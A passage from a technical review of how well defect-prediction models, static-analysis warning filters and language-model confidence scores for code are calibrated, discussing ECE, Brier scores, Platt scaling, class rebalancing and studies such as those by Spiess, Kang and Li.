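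The data come from Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and OpenStack, a cloud-computing platform. Qt contributes 25,150 changes, of which 2,002 (8%) are labeled defective, and OpenStack contributes 12,374, of which 1,616 (13%) are. The researchers set aside 2,571 Qt changes and 1,331 OpenStack changes for a final test. They split the rest at random into ten parts, trained a model on nine and measured it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had measured on every part once. They then ran the most accurate of the ten models on the test changes. They repeated the whole procedure ten times, which gave 110 measurements for each model on each project. To try Platt scaling and temperature scaling, they trained on eight parts, fitted the correction on the ninth, and measured the result on the tenth.

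The table gives the average results on the test changes, with ECE computed over 15 bins of equal width.

| Model and project | ECE, raw | ECE, Platt | ECE, temperature | Brier, raw | Brier, Platt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepJIT, OpenStack | 35% | 2% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| DeepJIT, Qt | 33% | 2% | 34% | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| CodeBERT4JIT, OpenStack | 12% | 4% | 6% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CodeBERT4JIT, Qt | 8% | 2% | 4% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
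| LApredict, OpenStack | 9% | 8% | 9% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| LApredict, Qt | 3% | 3% | 2% | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With bins of equal count, LApredict's raw ECE on Qt is 2%, so the raw results range from 2% to 35%.

DeepJIT's raw probabilities are far too high. On Qt, it overestimates the risk in most bins. If it did so in every bin, an ECE of 33% would mean that its average predicted probability was about 41%, when only about 8% of changes are defective. The probabilities for the 2,571 test changes would then add up to about 1,050 expected defective changes, instead of about 200.

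After Platt scaling, DeepJIT and CodeBERT4JIT both get better Brier scores than they would by always stating the base rate. Doing that would score about 0.074 on Qt and 0.113 on OpenStack, assuming that the test changes have the same share of defects as the full data. The models' raw scores are all worse than that, so their skill is negative. Platt scaling raises the skill of both models to roughly 0.1 on OpenStack and 0.2 on Qt, though these figures are approximate because the published scores are rounded. With many of the measures that Spiess and colleagues rescaled, by contrast, the correction simply moved every score to the base rate.

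LApredict's Brier scores are harder to interpret. With 8% of changes defective and an ECE of 3%, its score on Qt should be close to 0.07 or lower, but it is 0.12. A score that high would fit a set of changes in which about 14% were defective. LApredict may have been tested on a different mix of changes from the other two models, so its Brier scores can't be fairly compared with theirs.

### How rebalancing distorts probabilities

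DeepJIT's training probably explains much of its overestimation. Hoang and colleagues penalized the model more for missing a defective change than for raising a false alarm. They did this because when 92% of changes are clean, a model can be right 92% of the time by calling every change clean, but it will find no defects.

This changes the probability that the model has an incentive to state. Let *p* be the true probability of a defect in a group of similar changes, *q* the stated probability, and *w* the number of times more heavily that training weights defective changes. The average penalty is

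−[w·p·ln q + (1 − p)·ln(1 − q)]

and it is smallest when

q = w·p / (w·p + 1 − p)

With *w* = 1, the best answer is the true probability. With *w* = 9, a true probability of 2% becomes about 16%, 10% becomes 50%, and 40% becomes 86%. Shahini and colleagues did not test whether the weighting caused DeepJIT's errors, but the errors are in the direction the formula predicts.

The formula also suggests why Platt scaling worked for DeepJIT and temperature scaling did not. Weighting multiplies the odds of a defect by *w*, which adds ln *w* to every score on the log-odds scale. Platt scaling can subtract that amount through its constant *b*. Temperature scaling has no such constant, so it can only move probabilities toward or away from 50%. Moving every OpenStack score to 50% would still leave an ECE of 37%, because only 13% of the changes are defective.

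Many teams get the same distortion by rebalancing the training data so that about half the cases are defective. Oversampling repeats defective cases, and undersampling discards clean ones. SMOTE, another common method, creates artificial defective cases that resemble real ones. The model then learns from data in which defects are common but gives probabilities for a project in which they are rare. A team that keeps all the defective changes but only one in nine of the clean ones multiplies the odds of a defect in the training data by nine, so the formula applies with *w* = 9.

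In *The Impact of Class Rebalancing Techniques*, Tantithamthavorn, Hassan and Matsumoto (2018) tested rebalancing on 101 defect datasets, whose cases were parts of programs, such as files, rather than changes. They rebalanced only the training data and measured the models on data with the original mix of defective and clean cases. Undersampling raised recall by 18 percentage points on average, SMOTE by 10 and oversampling by 7, but precision fell, by as much as 57 points.

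Rebalancing hardly changed discrimination, which the researchers measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defective case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. For the middle half of the models, AUC changed by between −0.8 and +0.5 percentage points. The Brier score and another measure of calibration did change, and Tantithamthavorn and colleagues conclude that rebalancing mainly affects the probability scores. They still recommend rebalancing to teams that want higher recall.

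A team can also raise recall by lowering the probability threshold for flagging changes, without changing the probabilities themselves. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* compared this approach with rebalancing the data for logistic regression, using simulations and data on ovarian cancer. Rebalancing made the models strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer outcome. It improved the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, but changing the threshold gave similar results.

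If the distortion follows the formula exactly, a team can reverse it:

p = q / (q + w·(1 − q))

This may not be enough in practice. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested tree-based models on five public datasets. On the most unbalanced one, with 70 common cases for every rare one, undersampling raised ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. The paper attributes this largely to how little training data was left. SMOTE raised ECE by only 0.009, but the formula could not correct the increase, because SMOTE's artificial cases change what a defective case looks like as well as how common it is. Platt scaling worked much better than the formula.

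However, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, describes simulations in which models trained without rebalancing were always at least as well calibrated as rebalanced ones, and in which later correction could not always undo the harm from rebalancing. Training on the original mix of defective and clean changes is safest. A team that rebalances anyway should fit the correction on changes with the project's real defect rate, because Platt scaling fitted on rebalanced data will preserve the inflated probabilities.

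How much rebalancing harms calibration also depends on the model. *Understanding Software Defect Prediction* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 types of model on 36 datasets, again of program parts. Three of the types rebalance their data as they train. One of them, a balanced random forest, had the lowest ECE of all 16, at 0.10, but the other two had 0.27 and 0.28. A team could not have picked the well-calibrated models by how well they ranked cases, because models with a higher AUC tended to be only slightly better calibrated (the correlation between AUC and ECE was −0.26).

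### What happens to a tool that flags at 50%

Platt scaling fixed DeepJIT's calibration but lowered the probabilities of changes the model had classified as defective to below 0.5. The same happened with CodeBERT4JIT. A tool that flags only changes with a probability of at least 0.5 would then flag almost nothing, even though the model still ranks the changes in the same order.

Shahini and colleagues treat the low probabilities as a complication of Platt scaling that calls for a new threshold, but the probabilities are not wrong. If 10% of changes are defective and the model can identify a group in which 30% are, 30% is the right probability for that group. The threshold needs to change because the old one suited the inflated scores.

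The team can find the equivalent threshold from the Platt curve. A raw score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so the curve maps it to 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*)). With *b* = −2.2, that is about 0.10, so flagging at 0.10 after the correction selects the same changes as flagging at 0.5 before it. Calibrated probabilities also let the team choose a threshold by cost. If missing a defect costs nine times as much as inspecting a clean change, the two expected costs are equal at a probability of 10%, and inspecting has the lower expected cost above that.

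LApredict shows that a model can have a low ECE and still be of little use for finding defects. Its ECE on Qt is about 3%, but at the usual threshold of 0.5 its recall is 0.024 and its precision is 0.37. For every 1,000 defective changes, it flags 24 and raises about 41 false alarms. A team that chose the model with the lowest ECE and kept that threshold would miss almost all the defective changes.

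Despite its low recall, LApredict ranks changes by risk much better than chance. Its AUC on Qt is 0.74, and random guessing would give 0.5. The recall is low because LApredict uses little more than the size of a change, which is rarely enough to justify a probability above 50%. In the earlier example, where the odds double with each tenfold increase in size, a change would have to add about 180,000 lines to reach 50%. With a lower threshold, LApredict would catch more defects but also raise more false alarms.

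The low ECE also hides errors at the higher scores. Most of LApredict's probabilities are low, and these match the observed frequencies well. Above 0.3, the probabilities are too high in some ranges and too low in others, but those ranges contain so few changes that they barely affect the average. Shahini and colleagues also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. On Qt, it is 99 percentage points with bins of equal width but 8 with bins of equal count. A single clean change with a score near 1, alone in its bin, is enough to produce a gap of 99 points. The equal-width figure may therefore reflect a handful of changes, which equal-count bins average with many others. A team can't use either figure to judge how far to trust a score of 60%.

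Platt scaling made little difference to LApredict, which is already a logistic curve fitted to past outcomes. That fit does not guarantee good calibration on new changes. On OpenStack, LApredict's ECE on the test changes was 9%, the top of the 1% to 9% range in cross-validation. The test changes may have differed from the training changes, and such differences grow as a project changes over time. Splitting the data randomly can hide this problem, because the model trains on some changes made after the ones it scores. Hoang and colleagues found that DeepJIT's AUC on Qt was almost the same when it trained only on earlier changes, but they did not measure calibration.

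### Calibration of newer code models

Of the three models, only CodeBERT4JIT is built on a language model, CodeBERT, which is small by current standards. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested CodeBERT and six other models, four of which have 3 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). They trained all seven further on two tasks. The first is to decide whether a function from CodeChef, a programming-contest site, is correct, gives wrong output, runs too slowly or crashes. The second is to decide whether a function from the Devign dataset is vulnerable.

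The four larger models were less accurate than the three smaller ones on the CodeChef task, at 76% to 80% compared with 82% to 85%. CodeBERT's confidence in its own answers had an ECE of 9.7% on CodeChef and 14.6% on Devign. Temperature scaling raised these errors to 11.4% and 20.3%. Platt scaling usually reduced ECE sharply, as did isotonic regression, which replaces Platt scaling's logistic curve with a series of rising steps.

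On Devign, the models' raw confidence was a poor estimate of the probability that an answer was right, but it was still useful for ranking answers. The models' accuracy was between 60% and 64%, so always giving a model's overall accuracy as that probability would produce a Brier score of 0.23 to 0.24. The models' own confidence scored between about 0.225 and 0.244, which is little or no improvement. CodeBERT was right on 63% of all the functions, but its accuracy averaged about 75% as the researchers withheld more and more of its least confident answers. Correcting its scores reduced ECE to roughly 2% to 3% in several cases and left that average almost unchanged.

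Rathnasuriya and Yang also tested uncertainty measures that are not meant as probabilities. When one of these was treated as a probability, CodeBERT's ECE on CodeChef was 72%. Isotonic regression cut the ECE to 0.1%, but the measure was still worse than ordinary confidence at identifying which answers to withhold. A team comparing only the corrected ECEs might have chosen it.

These results do not carry over directly to code review. About 66% of the CodeChef functions are faulty and 54% of the Devign functions are labeled vulnerable, whereas only 8% of changes in Qt and 13% in OpenStack are defective. The scores also measure confidence in the model's answer, so they need the same conversion as the scores on OpenAI's verdicts. The models see isolated functions, without the change or the rest of the project.

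In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon's Prime Video, language models measure features of each change and a small conventional classifier estimates the risk. A team could train that classifier on the original mix of outcomes and correct its estimates with Platt scaling, without altering the language model. The predicted event may also be narrower than a defect. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes scores such as Meta's Diff Risk Score as estimates of the likelihood that a change will cause a service outage, so a change can have a low outage risk and still be likely to contain a bug.

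## Static analysis warnings and estimates that they are real

Just-in-time models score a whole change, while a static analyzer, which checks code without running it, flags a possible fault on a particular line, such as a division by zero. Teams used static analyzers long before AI reviewers existed. With their warnings, as with an AI reviewer's findings, the question is how likely each one is to be real.

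### Sound and heuristic analyzers

Some analyzers look for patterns that often indicate bugs. FindBugs, a tool for Java programs, has more than 400 such patterns. Other analyzers work out which values a program could compute. Suppose a program reads a whole number from a user and writes to that position in an array with positions 0 to 15. If the program first checks only that the number is below 16, the number could still be negative, so the analyzer warns. If the program also checks that the number is at least 0, only 0 to 15 remain possible and the warning disappears.

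By Rice's theorem, no analyzer can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether running it could produce a given kind of fault, so designers have to choose which mistakes to accept. A sound analyzer overestimates what the program can do. If it reports no faults of a given kind, no run of the program has that kind of fault, provided the analyzer's assumptions hold (about compiler settings, for example).

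*Correlation Exploitation in Error Ranking* (Kremenek, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2004) describes how an analyzer produces false alarms when it overestimates what a program can do. For example, a function might take a lock if a setting is on, and later release the lock if the same setting is on. An analyzer that treats the two tests as unrelated considers four paths through the function, when only two are possible. On one of the impossible paths, the function takes the lock and never releases it, so the analyzer warns.

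A heuristic analyzer such as FindBugs promises neither to find every fault nor to avoid false alarms. (Terminology varies. Heckman and Williams (2010), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Actionable Alert Identification Techniques*, call a tool "sound" if all its warnings are real.)

Neither sound nor heuristic analyzers produce a probability. When a sound analyzer reports no warnings, the code is guaranteed to be free of the faults it checks for, provided its assumptions hold, much as with a formal proof. A warning from a sound analyzer means only that it could not rule the fault out, so the share of such warnings that are real could be 2% or 90%. A warning from a heuristic analyzer means that the code matched a rule, and rules differ greatly in how often they are right.

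In Kremenek and colleagues' data, the share of warnings that were real varied widely between checkers. In Linux, a checker for calls that could freeze the system gave 181 warnings, of which 161 (89%) were real, while a checker for locks gave 66, of which 16 (24%) were real. In a commercial system, one checker gave 74 warnings, of which 2 (3%) were real.

A team that keeps such records could assign a probability of 89% to every warning from the first checker and 24% to every warning from the second. These would be calibrated as long as the rates stayed the same, but they would not help anyone tell the 16 real lock warnings from the 50 false ones.

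### How z-ranking scores a warning

*Z-Ranking* (Kremenek and Engler, 2003) scores warnings by how often the code passes the same check, information that most tools discard. If a program takes a certain lock in 100 places and releases it in 99, the exception is probably a bug. But if it appears to break the rule in 16 places out of 20, the analyzer has more likely misunderstood the code, because working software rarely makes the same mistake that often.

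The method puts related checks into groups, for example all those that involve the same lock. If a group has *n* checks, of which a share *p̂* passed, and *p*₀ is a reference pass rate, the score is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

The table shows the scores for four groups with a reference rate of 90%.

| Checks | Passed | Warnings | Pass rate | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99 | 1 | 99% | 3.0 |
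| 200 | 190 | 10 | 95% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 95% | 0.7 |
| 20 | 4 | 16 | 20% | −10.4 |

Developers read the warnings from the top of the list. Two groups of checks with the same 95% pass rate get different scores if one has 200 checks and the other has 20, because the larger group is stronger evidence that the code usually follows the rule.

A z-score of 3 means that the pass rate is three standard errors above the reference rate. It is not a probability that the warning is real. A team could turn scores into probabilities by applying Platt scaling to a labeled sample of warnings.

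The ranking also assumes that many failed checks together come from an analyzer error. This is often true. In one Linux USB driver, a single construct that the lock checker could not handle caused 14 false alarms. But Kremenek and colleagues found individual Linux routines with 17, 23 and 28 real violations of one rule, which they attribute to programmers not knowing the rule. If z-ranking grouped the checks by routine, these bugs could end up near the bottom of the list.

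Their 2004 method, Feedback-Rank, instead updates the order of warnings as developers inspect them. It relies on the tendency of warnings in the same function to be all real or all false. In Linux, 65% of warnings were real overall, but the share was 91% when another warning in the same function had proved real and 22% when another had proved false. On average, developers using the method met two to eight times fewer false alarms than they would have if they had inspected the warnings in random order.

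The 91% and 22% are observed frequencies, so unlike z-scores, they can be used as probabilities. However, only 35% of the warnings were in the same function as another warning. Grouping by file raises that to 70% in Linux, but warnings in the same file are more often a mix of real and false than warnings in the same function.

### Predicting which warnings developers will fix

Later researchers trained classifiers to predict whether a warning is "actionable", meaning that developers would fix it, rather than whether it is real. Heckman and Williams reviewed 18 studies that classify or rank warnings this way. They cite earlier findings that 35% to 91% of warnings were not actionable. Only seven of the studies reported precision.

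*Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools* (Kang, Aw and Lo, 2022) reproduced the strong results of earlier classifiers that predict whether a warning is real, but found two errors in the experiments behind them. The classifiers used 23 "Golden Features" of a warning and its surroundings, such as the age of the file, and had reached up to 98% precision, 96% recall and an AUC of 99.5%.

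The data were 31,058 FindBugs warnings from two versions of each of nine Java projects, taken up to six months apart. The classifier trained on the earlier version and predicted which warnings in the later one were actionable. To label the warnings, the researchers looked at each project about two years later. They counted a warning as actionable if it had disappeared but its file still existed, and as a false alarm if the warning was still there.

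One error was that five of the features included the label being predicted. For example, one feature was the number of actionable warnings in the same file minus the number of false alarms, divided by the total. The code computed it from labels from two years later, which aren't available when a warning first appears, and it counted the warning being predicted. If a file has only one warning, the feature is therefore +1 when that warning is actionable and −1 when it is not.

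The other error was that most warnings in the later version were already in the earlier one, with the same label, so the classifier was tested on cases it had trained on. Removing the duplicates cut the test set from 15,695 warnings to 2,615. A crude program that copied the label of a training warning with the same class name and bug pattern had an F1 of 0.75 before the duplicates were removed.

The table gives averages over the projects, and compares the classifier with simply calling every warning actionable.

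| Test | F1, classifier | F1, "all actionable" | AUC, classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.88 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Leaked features removed | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Both removed | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

With both errors corrected, the classifier had a lower F1 than the trivial rule, though it still ranked warnings somewhat better than chance. Kang and colleagues also rebuilt the leaked features using only information available at the time of prediction. F1 rose to 0.38, still below the trivial rule's 0.43 on the projects they could test.

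They did not measure calibration, but the same leak would have made it look excellent. A classifier whose inputs reveal the answer learns to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, and in a leaky test it is nearly always right. On new warnings without the leaked information, the same extreme probabilities would often be wrong.

The choice of outcome window is a problem here too, because it changes which warnings are labeled actionable. When Kang and colleagues looked four years ahead instead of two, the average share of actionable warnings rose from 40% to 54%. In Derby, a database, it rose from 10% to 66%.

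A warning can also disappear without anyone fixing it. Two of the researchers examined 1,357 vanished warnings and confirmed only 49% as actionable. They judged 13% to be false alarms and could not decide about the other 38%, often because developers had rewritten the code for unrelated reasons. When only the confirmed cases were counted as actionable, the classifier's F1 rose to about 0.6, slightly better than the trivial rule's 0.57, so the bad labels had lowered its measured performance.

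### Language models as filters

A newer approach is to show a language model each warning with the relevant code, ask whether the warning is real, and hide the ones it judges false. This saves time if the model is right, but it can also hide real bugs that the analyzer had already found.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on 433 warnings from the advertising software of Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Tencent's reviewers had found 328 false and 105 real, typically spending 10 to 20 minutes on each. The best filter, LLM4PFA (2025), uses static analysis to collect the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the suspected fault. A language model then judges whether they can all hold at once.

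In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested their system, EVIDENT, on 200 warnings about Android device drivers, of which 160 were false and 40 were real. They compared it with BugLens, a filter from 2025, and with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could search the whole source code. In the table, the Tencent ranges cover four models, and the Android results all use GPT-5.5.

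| Warnings | Filter | False alarms removed | Real bugs dismissed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent | Plain prompt | 26–52% | 16–38% |
| Tencent | LLM4PFA | 94–98% | 12–25% |
| Android | Codex | 78% | 45% |
| Android | Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | 77% | 28% |
| Android | BugLens | 79% | 35% |
| Android | EVIDENT | 64% | 0% |

Both studies report error rates for yes-or-no verdicts, not the calibration of stated confidence. These rates can still give a rough probability that a warning is real, given the verdict. When LLM4PFA ran on Claude Opus 4, 83% of the warnings it kept and 4% of those it dismissed were real. Codex dismissed 142 of the Android warnings, and 18 of those (13%) were real. Since 20% of all the Android warnings were real, a dismissal by Codex was only weak evidence that a warning was false.

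These probabilities apply only to similar mixes of real and false warnings. Du and colleagues left out many false alarms whose surrounding code was unavailable. They estimate that over 90% of Tencent's warnings are false when these are included. If 10% of the warnings were real and LLM4PFA's error rates stayed the same, about 62% of the warnings it keeps would be real, rather than 83%.

### Why dismissing a warning is harder than confirming it

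A reviewer can confirm a bug with one run of the program that triggers it but, as Li and colleagues point out, has to rule out every such run to dismiss the warning. They give the example of an Android audio driver that rejects any count above 16 before writing to an array of 16 items. The check looks sufficient, and both an earlier language-model filter and human reviewers missed the bug. But the count is a 64-bit number that can be negative, and the driver shortens it to 32 bits after the check. The value −(2³² − 17) passes the check, becomes 17, and makes the driver write past the end of the array.

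EVIDENT leaves the decision to a sound analyzer, Frama-C/Eva. This analyzer cannot precisely analyze the whole Linux kernel, so the language model writes a small program, called a harness, that sets up only the part of the driver the warning depends on. The numerical inputs must cover every value their type allows, and automatic checks look for signs that the harness has cut out a relevant path. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if the harness passes these checks and the analyzer proves that the fault cannot occur in the harness.

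Li and colleagues also tested giving the model more freedom. When GPT-5.5 could choose the input ranges and no checks followed, the system dismissed 9 of the 40 real bugs, 8 of them because the ranges were too narrow. When GPT-5.5 instead made the final decision after seeing the analyzer's results, it dismissed 4 real bugs and removed slightly fewer false alarms than the analyzer did alone.

EVIDENT missed none of the 40 bugs, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that it will never miss one. The analyzer's proof covers the harness, and the checks cannot establish that the harness preserves every dangerous run of the original driver. Even if the 40 bugs were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as about 7%. They probably were not independent, since 39 came from the same detector and from just two groups of drivers. EVIDENT's caution also leaves developers with 98 of the 200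 warnings to inspect.

### When accuracy mostly reflects the mix of warnings

Many warnings concern coding standards rather than crashes or security flaws. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on 704 warnings of this broader kind from the Java analyzers PMD and SonarQube. The code came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, and Tomcat, a web server. The models' accuracy ranged from 61% to 95%, depending on the model and the set of warnings.

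Some of these accuracies are close to what giving every warning the same label would achieve. For PMD's warnings on Tomcat, the models were right 61% to 68% of the time, while calling every warning false would have been right 62% of the time. For SonarQube's warnings on Tomcat, they were right 83% to 91% of the time, while calling every warning real would have been right 85% of the time. The models did clearly better on PMD's warnings about Stack Overflow code, where they were right 89% to 95% of the time and a single label would have been right 71% of the time. Three-quarters of those warnings came from one PMD rule about missing comments.

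On the two rules that caused the most errors, neither taking a vote among five answers nor having several copies of the model debate brought a significant improvement. The debate made Gemini 2.5 Pro significantly worse.

The prompt in this study defined a confidence scale, but the main results cover only the verdicts. The selection of warnings would also complicate a calibration test, because the researchers dropped every rule that had produced no false alarms in their samples. This raised the share of false alarms in PMD's Stack Overflow warnings from 18% to 71%. As with rebalanced training data, probabilities calibrated on this selection would understate how often PMD's ordinary warnings are real.

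## How language models produce confidence about code

Filters such as LLM4PFA return a yes-or-no verdict, but a language model can also give a number for how confident it is in its judgment of code. Different ways of getting that number can produce widely different results for the same code. Most published measurements test a model's confidence in code it has just written, whereas a reviewer usually judges code that someone else wrote.

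### Scores from token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If *p*ₜ is the probability of the token it chose at step *t*, and the output has *T* tokens, the main ways to combine these into one score are

average = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) / T

total = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T

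normalized total = total^(1/T)

minimum = the smallest pₜ

The table shows how far these can differ for two invented outputs.

| Output | Average | Total | Normalized total | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 tokens, 19 at 0.99 and one at 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| 200 tokens, all at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The doubtful token in the short output barely lowers the average. It noticeably lowers the total, but the total also gives the long output a low score just for being long.

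All four scores measure how predictable the text is, which is only loosely related to whether the code works. A mistake can have a high probability because it is common, and a correct variable name can have a low one because several other names would have worked equally well. When a model reviews code, the tokens it writes are those of its comment, so their probabilities would partly measure how predictable the comment's wording is.

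### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest method is to show the model the task and the code and ask how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that the code is correct. This works with any model, including those whose providers do not release token probabilities. However, the model generates this number as text, like the rest of its output, and nothing in the procedure ties it to how often the model is right.

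Another method is to ask whether the code is correct, allow only "True" or "False" as the answer, and take the probability of the token "True" as the score. Researchers call this P(True). Because the model may put some probability on variants such as "true", Spiess and colleagues also tested a normalized version:

score = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

If "True" has a probability of 0.45 and "False" 0.15, the normalized score is 0.75. Two pieces of code can both get the answer "True" and still have different scores.

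### Agreement among repeated samples

Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If an AI reviewer examines a change ten times and reports the same bug in seven of the runs, its agreement score for that bug is 70%. This score measures how stable the answer is, so a model that makes the same mistake every time still gets 100%.

For generated programs, researchers can group the samples by what the programs do. If a share *q*ⱼ of the samples falls in group *j*, the semantic entropy is

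H = −Σⱼ qⱼ · ln qⱼ

The entropy of the programs' behavior is 0 if they all behave alike and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two behaviors. A team would have to convert this entropy into a probability with something like Platt scaling.

Some studies measure a different quantity, the share of samples that pass tests. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, call this share P(True), although the model does not judge the code. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos had models write 20 programs for each task and used the share that passed security checks as the confidence in each program. This score had an ECE of 0.00 for every model, but only because the researchers computed it from the same outcomes they compared it with. A reviewer looking at a single change with no trusted tests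 cannot compute this score.

### What three early models showed

Spiess and colleagues made the first broad comparison of such scores for code in 2024. They used GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, all from 2023 or earlier, on five datasets. The models completed single lines in real Python projects (1,988 cases), wrote short functions (164 and 880 cases) and repaired one-line bugs (120 and 3,000 cases). An output counted as correct if it passed the tests, except in the larger repair dataset, which has no tests, so the output had to match the developers' fix exactly.

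Average and total token probabilities were poorly calibrated, with expected calibration error (ECE) ranging from 0.09 to 0.73. Only 52% of line completions with an average token probability above 90% passed their tests. That was better than the pass rate of about a third for all completions, so a high average was somewhat informative, but it greatly overstated the chance of passing.

The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 on line completion and on HumanEval, the smaller set of functions. "Rescaled" means after Platt scaling.

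| Score | Lines: raw ECE | Lines: raw skill | Lines: rescaled skill | Functions: raw ECE | Functions: raw skill | Functions: rescaled skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average probability | 0.46 | −0.87 | 0.08 | 0.23 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Total probability | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.63 | −1.70 | 0.15 |
| P(True) | 0.16 | −0.13 | 0.00 | 0.37 | −0.47 | 0.12 |
| P(True), normalized | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
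| Stated number | 0.42 | −0.92 | 0.00 | 0.22 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Length of the code | 0.46 | −0.99 | 0.00 | 0.15 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

The last row is a deliberately naive baseline that maps the number of characters to a value between 0 and 1. On the functions, it had a lower raw ECE than any of the real confidence scores.

After Platt scaling, no single score was best everywhere. Total probability had the highest skill on HumanEval and average probability had the highest on line completion, while P(True) had skill on GPT-3.5's functions but none on its line completions. The probability the model stated did worst, with a rescaled skill of at most 0.02 for any combination of model and dataset. On bug repair, every score had little or no skill even after rescaling.

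Examples in the prompt helped with line completion. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 five earlier completions, each marked correct or incorrect, before asking it True or False about a new one. Five random examples left the rescaled skill at 0, while five chosen for their similarity to the new case raised it to 0.15, with an ECE of 0.02. A team using this method needs a store of past cases with known outcomes, as it does for Platt scaling. In the study, Platt scaling could need more than 64 such cases before it improved on the base rate.

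A correction fitted on one task did not always work on another. Moving the correction for normalized P(True) between the two sets of functions lowered average skill only from 0.14 to 0.12. But when the researchers fitted the correction for total probability on line completions and applied it to functions, skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28, and ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54. This may be because a whole function has many more tokens than a line, so its total probability is usually much smaller, and a correction fitted on lines converts that into a low estimated chance of being correct. GPT-3.5's functions also passed the tests far more often (65% and 72%) than its line completions did (33%).

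### Why the least certain token matters in an edit

When a model edits existing code, it copies most of the tokens with probabilities close to 1. Whether the result is right depends on the few tokens that make up the edit. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin and colleagues reasoned that the minimum token probability would preserve the signal from those few tokens, which averaging would obscure.

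Researchers tested 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on three tasks: repairing 777 bugs, repairing 1,041 vulnerabilities flagged by a static analyzer, and revising code in response to 900 review comments. For each task, they fitted Platt scaling on separate cases.

On bug repair, the average token probabilities of correct and incorrect edits differed by only 0.01 to 0.03 for most models. The minimum token probabilities differed by 0.13 to 0.26 when an edit counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference fix. After Platt scaling, the normalized total probability also often had a low expected calibration error (ECE), but this was because it gave nearly every edit the same score.

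CodeLlama-70B matched the reference fix in 40.5% of cases, so always stating 40.5% would give a Brier score of about 0.24. The rescaled normalized total had an ECE of 0.03 but a Brier score of 0.24, no better than that constant guess. The rescaled minimum had a slightly worse ECE, 0.04, but a better Brier score, 0.20, which is a skill score of about 0.17. Its scores also covered eight of the ten bins, compared with two for the normalized total. The normalized total's rescaled scores went no higher than 0.44, so a developer who wanted to see only edits with at least a 60% chance of being right would see none.

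The results for vulnerability repair were weaker. The researchers counted a fix as correct if the analyzer's warning disappeared and no new one appeared. The minimum token probability separated correct from incorrect fixes by only 0.02 to 0.08. The average token probabilities all fell into a single bin for 11 of the 14 models, and the minimums did so for two. Fixes from Llama-3.1-70B, the most accurate model, passed the checks 72.9% of the time. Its rescaled minimum had a Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.198 for always predicting 72.9%. A model can assign a probability near 1 to every token in an unsafe fix, and then no score based on token probabilities will reveal the fault.

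A review comment may ask for something with several good answers, such as a better design for part of the code, so a low token probability may reflect a choice among them. The average and normalized total token probabilities ranked these edits more accurately than the minimum did. After rescaling, the minimum was usually better calibrated, but its expected calibration error (ECE) for exact matches was still mostly between 0.13 and 0.21.

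Lin and colleagues reduced this error by fitting separate curves to groups of similar cases. For CodeLlama-70B, ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.10. But they chose the grouping settings that gave the best calibration on the test cases, so the gain on new cases will probably be smaller. They found that a sample of 20% to 40% of the new cases was enough to choose good settings.

They also tried averaging only the least certain tokens and weighting each token by its influence on later ones, but neither was better overall than taking the single minimum.

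### Acting on uncertainty without checking the code

Rakasi and colleagues presented their comparison of five methods at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their three models are very small, with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. Two of the methods are the model's stated confidence and the pass rate over repeated samples. The third, mean token entropy, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and the fourth repeats that measurement with several wordings of the prompt. The fifth uses a small classifier, called a probe, to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activity after a single run.

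The table shows the correlation between each method's score and whether the model's program passed the HumanEval tests. Entropy rises as certainty falls, so a useful entropy score correlates negatively with passing. The published correlations for stated confidence are also negative.

| Method | Llama 3B | Qwen Coder 3B | DeepSeek Coder 1.3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean token entropy | −0.42 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
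| Entropy over several prompts | −0.63 | −0.48 | 0.02 |
| Semantic entropy probe | −0.20 | −0.48 | −0.42 |
| Stated number | −0.33 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Pass rate over samples | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

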